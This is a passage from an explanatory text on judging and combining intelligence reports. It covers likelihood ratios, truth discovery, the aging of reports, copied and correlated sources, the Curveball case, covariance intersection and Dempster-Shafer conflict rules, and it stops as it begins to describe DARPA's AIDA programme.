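The likelihood ratio is one row's entry divided by another's, in the column for what the source reported. By day, a report of tanks is 17 times as probable if there are tanks as if there are trucks (85/5). At night it is only twice as probable (40/20), but it is 20 times as probable with tanks as with an empty road (40/2). The night report is therefore weak evidence for tanks over trucks but good evidence that something is on the road, and a single reliability number could not express both.

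Pooling day and night in equal parts gives a ratio of 5 for tanks against trucks. If tanks and trucks are equally likely beforehand, an analyst using that ratio would put the chance of tanks at 83%, when it should be 94% by day and 67% at night.

The price of a detailed table is that each row needs its own checked cases. This one has 12 independent numbers, and splitting it by cloud cover and by distance would make 48. Where cases are few, evaluators can blend a row's own record with the overall rate:

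estimate = (errors in the row + s × overall rate) / (cases in the row + s)

Here s is the number of cases the overall rate should count for. Suppose the operator has mistaken trucks for tanks on 3 of 5 checked nights, his overall rate for that error is 12.5%, and s is 20. The estimate is then 5.5/25, or 22%, rather than the raw 60%. With 30 errors in 50 nights it would be 46%, since the row now has enough cases to outweigh the overall rate.

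Even a detailed table covers only conditions like those in which evaluators checked the source. This limit matters most for human sources who want to deceive. A double agent can send accurate reports about unimportant things for years so that one important false report will be believed.

### Truth discovery

Often nobody has checked what really happened. Truth discovery methods can still estimate the reliability of sources and the true answers together, using only the agreement among sources. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an early version in 1979, for combining doctors' differing assessments of the same patients. Language models that read conflicting documents and choose an answer also do a kind of truth discovery, without explicitly weighting the sources.

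In this example, a drone, an informant and a feed of social media posts each give a yes or no every morning for ten mornings on whether a convoy crossed the bridge. All three agree on two mornings. The informant disagrees with the other two on four mornings, the posts disagree on three, and the drone disagrees on one. The example assumes that a convoy is as likely to cross as not, and that each source is equally likely to be wrong whether or not one crossed, so the odds that a source is right equal its likelihood ratio.

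1. Take the majority answer for every morning as provisionally true.
2. Score each source against those answers, adding one imaginary right answer and one wrong one. The drone was right 9 times out of 10, so its odds are 10 to 2, or 5. The informant was right 6 times, which gives 1.4, and the posts 7 times, which gives 2.
3. Decide every morning again, multiplying the odds of the sources on each side. On the morning when the drone stood alone, it has 5 against 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 for the others. The answer flips to the drone's, with a probability of 64%.
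4. Score the sources again. The drone now has 10 out of 10 and odds of 11, the informant 5 out of 10 and odds of 1, and the posts 6 out of 10 and odds of 1.4.
5. Repeat until no answer changes. Here that happens at once, because the drone wins the disputed morning by 11 to 1.4, a probability of 89%.

Unlike a vote, the loop can let one good source overrule two mediocre ones. But the probability on the disputed morning rose from 64% to 89% without any new evidence, because the program marked the drone's report as correct and then used that result to raise its estimate of the drone's reliability. More careful versions reduce this effect by giving a source only partial credit when the answer is uncertain.

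Now suppose that the informant and the posts both repeat the same village rumour, and that the drone is right every morning. All three agree on five mornings, the drone disagrees with the other two on four, and the informant disagrees with the other two on one. The majority is therefore wrong on four mornings. Scored against the majority, the drone gets 6 out of 10 and odds of 1.4, the informant 9 out of 10 and odds of 5, and the posts 10 out of 10 and odds of 11. On the four mornings when the drone disagrees, the odds are 55 (5 × 11) for the rumour against 1.4 for the drone's report, so the program gives the wrong answer a probability of nearly 98%. It also rates the drone, its only perfect source, as the worst. More data in the same pattern makes the error worse, and with 100 mornings the probability would rise to 99.8%.

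The method depends on the sources making their mistakes independently and being right more often than not. Sources that are usually wrong produce the same pattern of agreement as sources that are usually right would if every true answer were reversed. Shared errors sometimes reveal that sources are not independent. Two honest witnesses will agree on many true things, but if they both misspell a village's name in the same odd way, their reports probably share an origin.

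Checking a few cases can also correct the loop. If evaluators look up two of the four disputed mornings on the bridge camera and fix those answers, the loop still accepts the rumour for the other two, by 6 to 3. If they look up three, the drone's odds rise to 5, the other sources' odds fall to 1.4 and 2, and the loop switches to the drone's answer for the fourth morning. Anyone offered a system that learns source reliability from agreement should ask how many of its cases somebody checked by other means, and whether they included the ones where a lone source disagreed.

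### Age

A report can be correct and still stop being evidence. Suppose an army unit uses a depot beside the bridge 20% of the time, and the informant reports that it is there today, which raises the probability to 67%. Units come and go, so over the following weeks the probability drifts back towards 20%. It doesn't fall to zero, because an old report that the unit was there is no sign that it is absent now. If half of the remaining difference disappears every ten days, the report loses its value like this:

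| Age of the report | Probability that the unit is there | Likelihood ratio the report still has |
|---|---|---|
| New | 67% | 8 |
| 10 days | 43% | 3.1 |
| 20 days | 32% | 1.9 |
| 30 days | 26% | 1.4 |
| 50 days | 21% | 1.1 |

How quickly a report goes out of date depends more on what it claims than on its source. One drone picture can show a concrete runway, which will still be there in ten years, and the aircraft parked on it, which may be gone within hours. A system that gives every drone report the same expiry time will discard the runway too early or keep the aircraft too long.

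The best way to set a decay rate is to go back and look. Say evaluators revisit 200 buildings that were in military use two years earlier, and find that 30 no longer are. If changes happen at a steady rate and buildings don't change back, the rate is:

λ = −ln(170/200) / 2 ≈ 0.081 per year

If buildings leave military use at a constant yearly rate λ, the share still in military use after t years is e^(−λt). With λ at about 0.082, a ten-year-old record would still be right about 44% of the time. This assumes that the rate is constant and that the buildings evaluators revisited to measure it were typical, and both assumptions are shaky. Many records can go out of date in the same week, when an army withdraws or a ceasefire starts, and a rate measured in peacetime will be too low for a war. If evaluators revisited buildings that somebody already had doubts about, the measured rate will be too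 high. Where there is no data, experts guess the rate, so it is worth finding out whether a system's decay rates were measured or guessed.

An analyst should count a report's age from the date somebody last observed the thing it describes, which databases often don't show clearly. The date on a record may be when the report arrived, when a clerk copied the entry from another system, or when somebody last reviewed it. A last-reviewed date shows only that a person or program processed the record that day. The reviewer may have only checked the coordinates and spelling, or looked again at the same old picture.

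A record of a barracks might rest on an image from eight years ago but have been reviewed last month. The formula gives a 99% chance that the building is still a barracks if we count from the review, but 52% if we count from the image. This difference matters for a record like the one that still placed the Minab school inside a military base.

A review adds information if the reviewer could have noticed a change. If he had a 30% chance of spotting that the barracks had closed, and found nothing, the 52% rises only to 61%. If he had new imagery and a 90% chance of spotting it, the 52% rises to 92%. To tell these reviews apart, a user needs to know the date of the review, what material the reviewer looked at, and when that material was produced.

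## Combining reports into one estimate

Suppose that a second bridge lies upstream, and that a convoy crosses it on one morning in ten. A satellite image shows long vehicles nearby, and such an image is four times as probable with a convoy as without one. Two news sites also report a convoy, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. If all three reports are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

odds = 1/9 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 100/9, a probability of 92%

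Now suppose that the second site copied its story from the first. Its ratio is then 1:

odds = 1/9 × 4 × 5 = 20/9, a probability of 69%

An officer who acts at 90% and waits at 70% would make opposite decisions in the two cases, although the three reports look the same.

### Partial copying

Usually nobody is sure whether the second site copied the first. Suppose a site working on its own reports a convoy on 50% of mornings when there is one and on 10% of other mornings, and there is a 10% chance that the second site reposts whatever the first one posts. The second report's likelihood ratio is its probability given the first report and a convoy, divided by its probability given the first report and no convoy. This is (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.9.

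| Chance that the second site reposts the first | Ratio of the second report | Probability of a convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 92% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 87% |
| 20% | 2.1 | 83% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 75% |
| 100% | 1 | 69% |

Even a small chance that the second site copies the first makes its agreement much weaker evidence. When there is no convoy, the second site would rarely report one on its own, so if it repeats the first site's false report, it has probably copied it. Even with a 10% chance of copying, more than half of the repeated false reports would be copies.

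### Correlated errors

Sources can also share errors without copying. Two image analysts who trained on the same pictures may both mistake a fuel lorry for a missile transporter. The usual measure is the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if one analyst's error reveals nothing about the other's and 1 if they always err together. If k estimates have errors of the same size, and every pair has the same correlation, then together they are worth this many independent estimates:

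effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The formula follows from the squared error of an average, which is σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k when each estimate has a squared error of σ².

| Number of estimates | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If equally accurate sources have errors with the same positive correlation ρ between every pair, any number of them is worth at most 1/ρ independent sources. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives such limits and finds that they are often remarkably low. An analyst deciding what to collect next may therefore gain more from one mediocre source of a new kind than from thirty good ones of the kind already in use.

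If the errors follow a bell curve, the combined likelihood ratio is a single report's ratio raised to the power of the effective number of reports. Two news sites, each with a ratio of 5, and a correlation of 0.5 between them have a combined ratio of 5^1.33, or 8.5, which puts the probability of the convoy at 79%. Forty such sites have a combined ratio of about 23. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would give about 10^28.

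Analysts have to estimate the correlation between sources from their errors, in cases where somebody has checked what happened. Two accurate sources agree nearly all the time because both are right, so their agreement doesn't show that they are dependent.

### Why a shared origin is hard to see

Dozens of papers can print the same press agency story under different headlines, some with a local reporter's name on it. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives the false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines and the premature obituary of Steve Jobs as examples of errors that spread this way.

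Databases cause a less obvious version of the problem. An analyst who can't tell from an image what a building is may look it up in the target register, find "barracks" and write that in the image report. Anyone who later compares the report with the register will find that they agree, but only because the analyst copied the register.

Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether reports from human sources are independent. Two services may be paying the same informant under different code names, and each will hide his identity from the other to protect him. Someone who reads both reports then can't tell that they come from the same person.

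Evidence can also be counted twice when headquarters share finished estimates. One headquarters sends its estimate to a second, which combines it with its own data and sends the result back, and the first then treats its own evidence as new. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024), a review of fusion when correlations are unknown, describes networks of vehicles in which it quickly becomes impossible to track which sensor supplied what. It also lists two causes of correlated errors that need no exchange of data. Sensors can interfere with each other, and two trackers that both assume steady motion will both be wrong when the target turns.

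### Curveball

The best-known case is American intelligence on Iraq's biological weapons before the 2003 war. In November 1999 an Iraqi later code-named Curveball arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. The BND shared his reports with the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which passed them to the CIA. There were almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005).

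The reports on Curveball moved further from his own words with each translation. He spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans wrote in German, and American translators turned that back into English. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, a collection of declassified documents and officials' accounts, notes that the BND refused the CIA access to both him and the original transcripts. The only American who had met him, a defence intelligence official, was not sure he was who he said he was.

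In October 2002 the US agencies' joint estimate changed from saying Iraq could have biological weapons to saying it had them. Its claims about mobile biological weapons plants relied mainly on Curveball. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that other sources had corroborated Curveball's eyewitness account. The account was false, and the CIA issued a formal notice against Curveball in June 2004. The WMD Commission, which President Bush had set up to investigate, called the reliance on Curveball the primary reason the agencies misjudged Iraq's biological programs.

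The analysts knew that all the reports came from one man. The problem was what they counted as support for him. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, wrote that when he asked colleagues in January 2003 what else backed the claim about the plants, they told him there was nothing. His superiors, George Tenet and John McLaughlin, deny that anyone warned them about the source, and Prados finds their denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

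The way analysts judged him was also circular. The Defense Intelligence Agency considered a source good if his information fitted the other material, and the CIA's weapons analysts took a similar view. By late 2002, the other material included a national estimate based largely on his own reports. According to the commission, he even influenced assessments of subjects on which he claimed no inside knowledge.

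The number of reports should have mattered little. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a man in his position would tell this story 50% of the time if the plants existed and 5% of the time if they didn't. His first report then has a likelihood ratio of 10. A man who made up a story to get asylum will keep telling it, so the next 99 reports are almost as probable if the story is false as if it is true, and the combined ratio stays near 10. Only a detail that somebody could check elsewhere, such as the location of a plant, could change it much.

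### Detecting copies

When many sources answer many questions, software can look for signs of copying. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes a method that treats shared errors as evidence of copying, as with the misspelled village name, because independent sources will often give the same right answer but rarely the same wrong one.

One formula for comparing independent and copying sources uses a source's error rate ε, the number n of possible wrong answers, and the share c of its answers that a copier copies. With the values from the formula's main test (ε = 0.2, n = 100, c = 0.8), the probability that two independent sources give the same wrong answer to a question is ε²/n, or 0.0004. If one copies from the other, the probability is about 0.16, 400 times higher. Copying makes a shared right answer only 1.2 times as probable, and a disagreement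 one fifth as probable.

Suppose that two news sites each name the unit responsible for ten attacks, and that before comparing their answers we put the chance of copying between them at 20%. They agree on eight attacks and differ on two. If all eight shared answers are right, the probability of copying falls to 4%. If one of the eight is wrong, it rises to 93%, and the second site's agreement counts for about a quarter of an independent report (1 − 0.8 × 0.93).

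The method needs detailed answers. If a question has only two possible wrong answers, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 8 instead of 400, so reports that say only whether a convoy crossed provide little evidence of copying. The method also depends on which answers are wrong, which the software is still trying to find out, so it works in repeated rounds, like the truth discovery methods described earlier. Dong and colleagues stress that it has to look for copying from the first round onward, because otherwise a widely copied source can win the first vote and its copiers will then appear to share only true answers.

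Their main test used 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about the authors. For 100 random books, they checked the results against the covers:

| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 71% |
| Weighting shops by estimated accuracy, ignoring copying | 79% |
| Detecting copying, ignoring accuracy | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
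| Both, with partial support from similar answers | 89% |

The last method found 508 pairs of shops that had probably copied, out of 2,916 pairs with at least ten books in common. Nobody checked whether those shops had copied, so the test shows only that the assumption improved the answers. In simulations with many copiers, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a plain vote, which is the village rumour problem again.

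They also simulated deliberate deception, with a group of falsifiers trying to plant false answers among 25 ordinary sources. A thousand falsifiers who only copied each other failed to plant one. But when the lead falsifier was right about everything else and the others copied it only 80% of the time, four falsifiers were enough to plant one false answer. Planting five this way took more than 700. It is therefore fairly easy to fool such software with the double agent's trick of building up a good record first.

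### Covariance intersection

Sometimes a headquarters receives finished estimates instead of reports. If it knows which evidence the estimates share, it can correct for the double counting. Suppose one unit has combined a satellite image (ratio 4) with an informant's message (8) to get 32, and another has combined the same image with a news report (5) to get 20. Multiplying the two estimates gives 640, which counts the image twice. Dividing by the image's ratio of 4 gives the right answer, 160.

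If the headquarters doesn't know what they share, it can use covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. It combines estimates of quantities, such as positions. Each estimate consists of a value x and a covariance matrix P, a table that holds the squared error in each direction and how the errors in different directions go together. The inverse of the matrix, P⁻¹, measures how much information the estimate contains. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the two amounts of information:

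P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹

x = P (ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂), with ω between 0 and 1

Covariance intersection weights the information in each estimate, whereas the formula for independent estimates adds it in full. With a weight of one half on each, covariance intersection is equivalent to doubling both squared errors and then treating the estimates as independent. If neither input understates its error, the combined estimate won't either, whatever the true correlation between them.

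How much this caution costs depends on whether the estimates have the same weaknesses:

| Errors of the two estimates (east–west, north–south) | Combined error if independent | Covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km, 5 km and 5 km, 1 km | 0.98 km each way | 1.39 km each way |
| 2 km, 2 km and 2 km, 2 km | 1.41 km each way | 2 km each way |

In the first row, the method still removes both 5 km errors. In the second row, it gains nothing, because one estimate might be a copy of the other. For a single quantity, such as the time of an explosion, it picks the estimate with the smaller error.

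Software usually chooses the weight that minimises either the sum of the squared errors or the area of the error ellipse on the map, and the two can give different answers. A fixed weight of one half is quicker, but the combined estimate can be worse than one of the originals. In an example from Forsling and colleagues, one estimate has squared errors of 1 and 1 and another has 10 and 0.5. Equal weights give a total squared error of about 2.5, compared with 2 for the first estimate alone. The best weight for the first estimate is about 0.97, and even that reduces the total by less than 0.1%. With three or more estimates, choosing all the weights together is better than combining two and then adding the third. In another of their examples, choosing them together gave a total of 7.9 instead of 8.4.

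*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proves that no method can guarantee a tighter error bound than covariance intersection when the correlation between two estimates is completely unknown. This doesn't always hold for three or more estimates. But the correlation is rarely completely unknown, and the extreme correlations that covariance intersection allows for seldom occur. *State Estimation* (2026) criticises the method for treating all data as totally correlated and having no way to use any independent information they contain.

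Forsling and colleagues show in a simulation that combining estimates can understate or overstate the error. Two vehicles track a white van as it approaches a junction and turns left, and they exchange and combine their estimates. The researchers ran this 1,000 times and compared the real errors with each method's stated errors. Treating the estimates as independent made the stated errors far too small during the turn. In one plotted run, the estimate overshot the corner because its stated error was already so small that new measurements hardly changed it. Covariance intersection made the stated errors too large. Two less cautious methods related to it came closer. Inverse covariance intersection assumes that the estimates depend on each other only through some unknown shared information, and its stated errors were still somewhat too large. The largest ellipsoid method removes the most information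 that the estimates could share, by one measure. Its stated errors were about right most of the time, but they aren't always guaranteed to be large enough.

Split covariance intersection, another variant, discounts only the parts of two estimates that might overlap and counts the rest in full. It is often the sensible choice for intelligence because analysts usually know that some inputs are independent of each other.

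The same idea works for yes-or-no claims if you raise each ratio to its weight before multiplying, with weights that add up to 1. The two news sites' ratios of 5 then combine to 5, the same result as if one site had copied the other. Forsling and colleagues warn that this version avoids double counting but lacks the original's guarantee about errors.

### Dempster-Shafer belief functions

Bayes' rule requires a starting probability and a likelihood for every report under every possibility. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed an alternative in the 1960s and 1970s for less detailed evidence. It lets an analyst assign weight, called mass, to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. The masses from one source add up to 1, and mass on the set of all possibilities stands for "don't know".

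Suppose that the vehicles on the road are tanks, army trucks or civilian lorries. An analyst puts a mass of 0.7 on "tanks or army trucks" because the image shows military markings, and leaves 0.3 on "any of the three". An informant says that they are army trucks, and the analyst puts 0.6 on "army trucks" and 0.4 on "any". Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, and gives the product to whatever the two sets have in common:

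| | Informant: army trucks (0.6) | Informant: any (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Image: tanks or army trucks (0.7) | army trucks, 0.42 | tanks or army trucks, 0.28 |
| Image: any (0.3) | army trucks, 0.18 | any, 0.12 |

The final masses are 0.60 on "army trucks", 0.28 on "tanks or army trucks" and 0.12 on "any". The belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside it, which measures the evidence that supports the claim. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap with it, which measures how much of the evidence leaves the claim possible.

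| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Army trucks | 60% | 100% |
| Tanks | 0% | 40% |
| Military vehicles of either kind | 88% | 100% |
| Civilian lorries | 0% | 12% |

In general the rule is:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs whose overlap is A] / (1 − K)

K is the sum of the products for pairs that have nothing in common. Here the sources are compatible, so K is 0. When K is large, dividing by 1 − K can produce strange results, as in Lotfi Zadeh's example of contradictory sources.

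The gap between belief and plausibility is the method's main attraction. A probability of 50% can mean that good evidence points both ways or that there is no evidence, while a belief of 0% with a plausibility of 100% can only mean that nothing bears on the claim. However, masses are hard to check. Evaluators can count how often an informant reports a convoy when there is none, but it is much less clear what they should count to test a mass of 0.7 on "tanks or army trucks". A range is also harder for an officer to act on than a single probability.

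Dempster's rule doesn't solve the double-counting problem either, because it assumes independent evidence. If a second agency passes on the same informant's message and the analyst combines it as new, the belief in army trucks rises from 60% to 84%. Hummel and Manevitz (1987) point out this assumption in *Combining Bodies of Dependent Information* and propose a measure of dependence to correct for it.

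### Choosing a method

| Situation | Better choice |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have measured the sources' error rates, and analysts know where each report came from | Multiply likelihood ratios |
| Many sources give detailed answers to many questions, and some may copy | Detect copying, then discount the copies |
| Positions or other quantities arrive as finished estimates that may overlap | Covariance intersection, or a split version if some parts are known to be independent |
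| Reports narrow the possibilities without saying which one is true, and nobody can defend a starting probability | Dempster-Shafer |

Not knowing the starting odds isn't by itself a strong reason to give up Bayes' rule, because an analyst can run the calculation with several values. At the upstream bridge, the estimate with the copied story is 29% if a convoy crosses on one morning in 50, 69% if it crosses on one in 10, and 83% if it crosses on one in 5. If an officer would make the same decision at all three estimates, the analyst doesn't need to choose among them.

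In practice, a mixture often works best. Analysts can group the reports by possible origin, count each group as one report, and multiply the groups' ratios. At the upstream bridge, this gives a probability of 69%. Treating all three reports, including the image, as one group would leave only the strongest single ratio, 5, and give 36%. That is too low if the news sites never saw the image, so knowing a little about where reports came from can improve an estimate more than a better formula does.

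### Removing one source at a time

One check needs no theory. Take a source out, work out the answer again, put the source back and repeat with the next. For the upstream bridge, with the reports treated as independent, the results are:

| Reports used | Probability of a convoy |
|---|---|
| All three | 92% |
| Without the image | 74% |
| Without the first news site | 69% |
| Without the second news site | 69% |
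| Without either news site | 31% |

A large drop when one source is removed shows the user which source to examine first. It isn't always a fault, since one excellent source can justify a conclusion by itself. Drumheller in effect ran this check when he asked what supported the claim about mobile plants apart from Curveball.

Removing sources one at a time can miss copies, because the remaining copies keep the estimate high. If ten sites had printed the same story and a program had counted them all, removing any one would leave the estimate above 99.99%, while removing all ten would leave it at 31%. It is therefore important to remove together all the sources that could share an origin, such as the papers that use one agency, the reports from one informant or the labels that analysts took from one register.

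The check works only if the system has kept the separate reports and can redo the whole estimate from them. If the system used a source to match reports to events or to learn how reliable its sources are, deleting that source's ratio at the last step does not remove its influence on those earlier results.

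## When sources contradict each other

Multiplying likelihood ratios produces an estimate even when the reports contradict each other. Suppose a drone's report multiplies the odds that a convoy is at the bridge by 20, and an informant's report divides them by 20. The ratios cancel, and the estimate returns to the ordinary 20%, as if nobody had looked. But two good sources disagree, so either one of them is wrong or they are describing different things. Analysts can resolve the contradiction by finding out which. Software that stores only the final estimate keeps no record of the disagreement.

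### Finding the cause

| Cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Something changed between the reports | Both reports fit a plausible sequence of events | Compare the times of observation, and ask how fast such things change |
| The reports concern different places or objects | They disagree on several points at once | Undo the match and see whether each report fits an event of its own |
| A sensor is faulty | The same sensor disagrees with others about unrelated objects, in the same way | Point it at something whose position and type are known |
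| A stored record is wrong | Everyone who looks at the place disagrees with the record | Find the last observation behind the entry |
| Somebody is lying | The doubtful reports come through channels an opponent can reach, and they help him | Check a channel that he can't cheaply control |

A contradiction often has more than one possible cause, and the analyst has to compare their probabilities. For example, an army unit uses the depot beside the bridge 20% of the time. The informant, whose rates of true and false reports are still 80% and 10%, says the unit is there. Later a drone photographs an empty yard. Suppose the drone misses a unit 5% of the time and reports an empty yard correctly 95% of the time. As before, the probability that the unit is there moves halfway back to the usual 20% every ten days.

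| Gap between the reports | The unit has left | The informant was wrong | The drone missed the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 10 days | 45% | 51% | 4% |
| 30 days | 62% | 37% | 1% |

In every row the yard is at least 90% likely to be empty now, so an officer who only needs to know about today can ignore why the sources disagree. The cause does matter to the people who keep the informant's record. If they count every contradicted report as an error, they will mark her down for units that left after she saw them and give her next report too little weight.

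Reports wrongly matched to the same event tend to disagree on several details at once. If an image shows six trucks driving south and a witness describes ten tanks driving north, there were probably two convoys. If the reports differ only in the number of trucks, somebody probably miscounted.

A faulty sensor makes the same error repeatedly. Suppose a drone's reported positions differ from those in other sources on ten occasions, and all ten errors fall in the same quarter of the compass. If the errors were independent and equally likely to fall in any quarter, the chance of this would be about 4 in a million. The drone's navigation is almost certainly off, and engineers can correct all its reports at once.

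A stored record can be wrong because the building changed or because the entry was never right. Images from the year of the entry show which is the case. If a clerk swapped two coordinates, for example, those images will contradict the record too.

### Zadeh's example

Dempster's rule, which combines belief functions, hides contradictions in a particularly striking way. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh illustrated this with two doctors who examine the same patient. Doctor 1 puts a mass of 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a brain tumour. Doctor 2 puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. The rule multiplies the masses:

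| | Doctor 2: concussion (0.99) | Doctor 2: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1: meningitis (0.99) | contradiction, 0.9801 | contradiction, 0.0099 |
| Doctor 1: tumour (0.01) | contradiction, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

The contradictory products add up to K = 0.9999. The rule discards them and divides what is left by 1 − K, so the mass on a tumour is 0.0001 / 0.0001, or 1. The combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, although both doctors thought this very unlikely.

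Researchers have argued for decades about whether the fault lies in the rule or in the inputs. Florentin Smarandache and Jean Dezert, who developed a rival theory called DSmT, blame the rule. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the result is the same whatever the small masses are. Even if each doctor had split the mass equally between a tumour and their other diagnosis, Dempster's rule would still give a tumour with certainty. Rolf Haenni defended the rule and called such examples misleading. According to *An introduction to DSmT*, he solved a modified version of the problem and left the original unsolved.

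The defenders have a good case about the inputs. Doctor 1 put zero mass on concussion, which means it is impossible, and doctor 2 did the same for meningitis. If both are right, only a tumour remains. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the doctors' figures are read as likelihoods. But real doctors rarely mean exactly zero. If each had moved 0.001 from their preferred diagnosis to the other's, the combined mass on a tumour would have fallen from 100% to about 5%.

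But people do enter careless zeros, and Dempster's rule then produces certainty without warning. Critics reject the advice to check K before trusting the result because, as *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues, no theory tells the user beforehand when the result is safe. This is a fair objection to using the rule without supervision.

One remedy is discounting, which moves part of each source's mass to "don't know" to allow for the chance that the source is unreliable. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) notes that Dempster's rule treats its sources as equally reliable, but equally reliable sources can still be wrong. If analysts discount each doctor by just 1%, the mass on a tumour drops to 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion get 49% each.

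Another remedy is to change what happens to the contradictory mass. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* and *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compare several rules on a milder version of the example. With the masses used here, they give:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Dempster | Tumour 100% |
| Dempster, after a 10% discount on each doctor | Meningitis 47%, concussion 47%, tumour 1%, don't know 5% |
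| Smets | Contradiction 99.99%, tumour 0.01% |
| Yager | Don't know 99.99%, tumour 0.01% |
| Dubois and Prade | "Meningitis or concussion" 98%, with nearly all the rest on the other two pairs |
| Proportional redistribution | Meningitis and concussion about 50% each, tumour 1% or less |

Smets's rule keeps the contradiction visible and allows that the right diagnosis may not be on the list. Yager's rule turns the contradiction into ignorance, so the reader can't tell whether the doctors disagreed or nobody examined the patient. Proportional redistribution gives a result close to the average of the two doctors' opinions.

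Researchers still use the example to test new rules. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) presents a rule that gives 0.4999 to each of the two favoured answers, and counts this as a success because it matches intuition. But the example has no true diagnosis to compare with, and a surgeon learns nothing from an even split that the doctors hadn't already told him, so someone needs to examine the patient again.

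A system should report the amount of conflict beside its answer, whatever rule it uses. K is a rough measure of that conflict. If two doctors each assign 0.5 to meningitis and 0.5 to concussion, they agree completely, yet K is 0.5. A high K is therefore a reason to look at the reports, but it doesn't prove that they contradict each other.

### Policies for choosing an answer

A system that can't find the cause still has to do something. Many follow a fixed policy.

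Always accepting the newest report can replace strong evidence with weak evidence. Suppose an hour-old image comes from a source that is right 95% of the time, and a new post contradicting it comes from a source that is right 60% of the time. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the situation hasn't changed within the hour, the post has only a 7% chance of being right.

Trusting the most reliable source is better, but several weaker sources can outweigh it. If one source is right 90% of the time and three independent ones that are right 80% of the time contradict it, the three are right with a probability of 88%. A majority vote would probably be right in this case, but if the three sources were right only 60% of the time, their chance would fall to 27% and the vote would probably be wrong. Truth discovery methods try to learn how much weight to give each source, with the dangers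 already described.

When sources conflict, many organisations use the entry in their authoritative database. This keeps maps and names consistent, but an old entry can then override a new observation. The barracks record discussed earlier had a 52% chance of still being correct. A new image that is nine times as probable if the barracks has closed as if it is still open would lower that chance to 11%, but the policy would keep the label. An analyst's correction can also be stored where nobody sees it, as reportedly happened with a note about the school at Minab.

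Keeping rival accounts avoids an early choice, but showing only the most probable one can mislead users. Suppose a system holds three accounts of a night attack: a government battery fired (36%), a rebel battery fired from a farm (34%), or a rebel battery fired from a quarry (30%). The most probable account is that the government fired, yet the probability that rebels fired is 64%. *Probabilistic Conflict Resolution in Hierarchical Hypothesis Spaces* (2013) describes the same effect in image analysis, where the most probable single hypothesis may not belong to the best overall interpretation. Users should therefore see the probability of each claim, such as who fired, as well as of each account.

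Rival accounts also help analysts decide what to look at next. If a drone found no trace of a launch at the farm and this ruled the farm out, the government's share would rise to 55%. *Natural Language Input, Semantic Track Representation, and LLM Inference* (2026) proposes a maritime system that stores the source, time and confidence of each report and uses a language model to rank the hypotheses and suggest further observations. Language models may not handle conflicting reports well enough to do this.

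The last policy is to abstain and pass the case to a person or to further collection. This delays the answer, and if the system abstains whenever its sources disagree, an opponent who can plant one false report about a place can stop the system from answering about it.

| Policy | What it gets wrong | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Newest wins | Late, weak reports and reposts replace better ones | Estimates flip back and forth as reports arrive |
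| Most reliable wins | It ignores several good sources that agree against the best one | The top source's version always stands, so nobody finds its errors |
| Authoritative database wins | Outdated entries survive new observations | Corrections pile up, and the same places keep causing contradictions |
| Majority wins | Copies count as votes | The answer changes when analysts group sources by origin |
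| Keep rival accounts | Users may read only the top one | The list keeps growing, or users almost always choose the first entry |
| Abstain | Decisions stall, and opponents can cause this | Abstentions cluster at certain places or times |

The right policy for resolving a contradiction depends on the kind of fact. A convoy's location should usually come from the newest good observation, and a unit's official name from a register. It helps to know which policy a system uses for each field and whether it keeps the reports it rejects, because nobody can properly review a decision without them.

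### AIDA: asking for several accounts

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA) to build software that keeps rival accounts of what happened. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the systems in 2019, 2020 and 2022, after a pilot in 2018.

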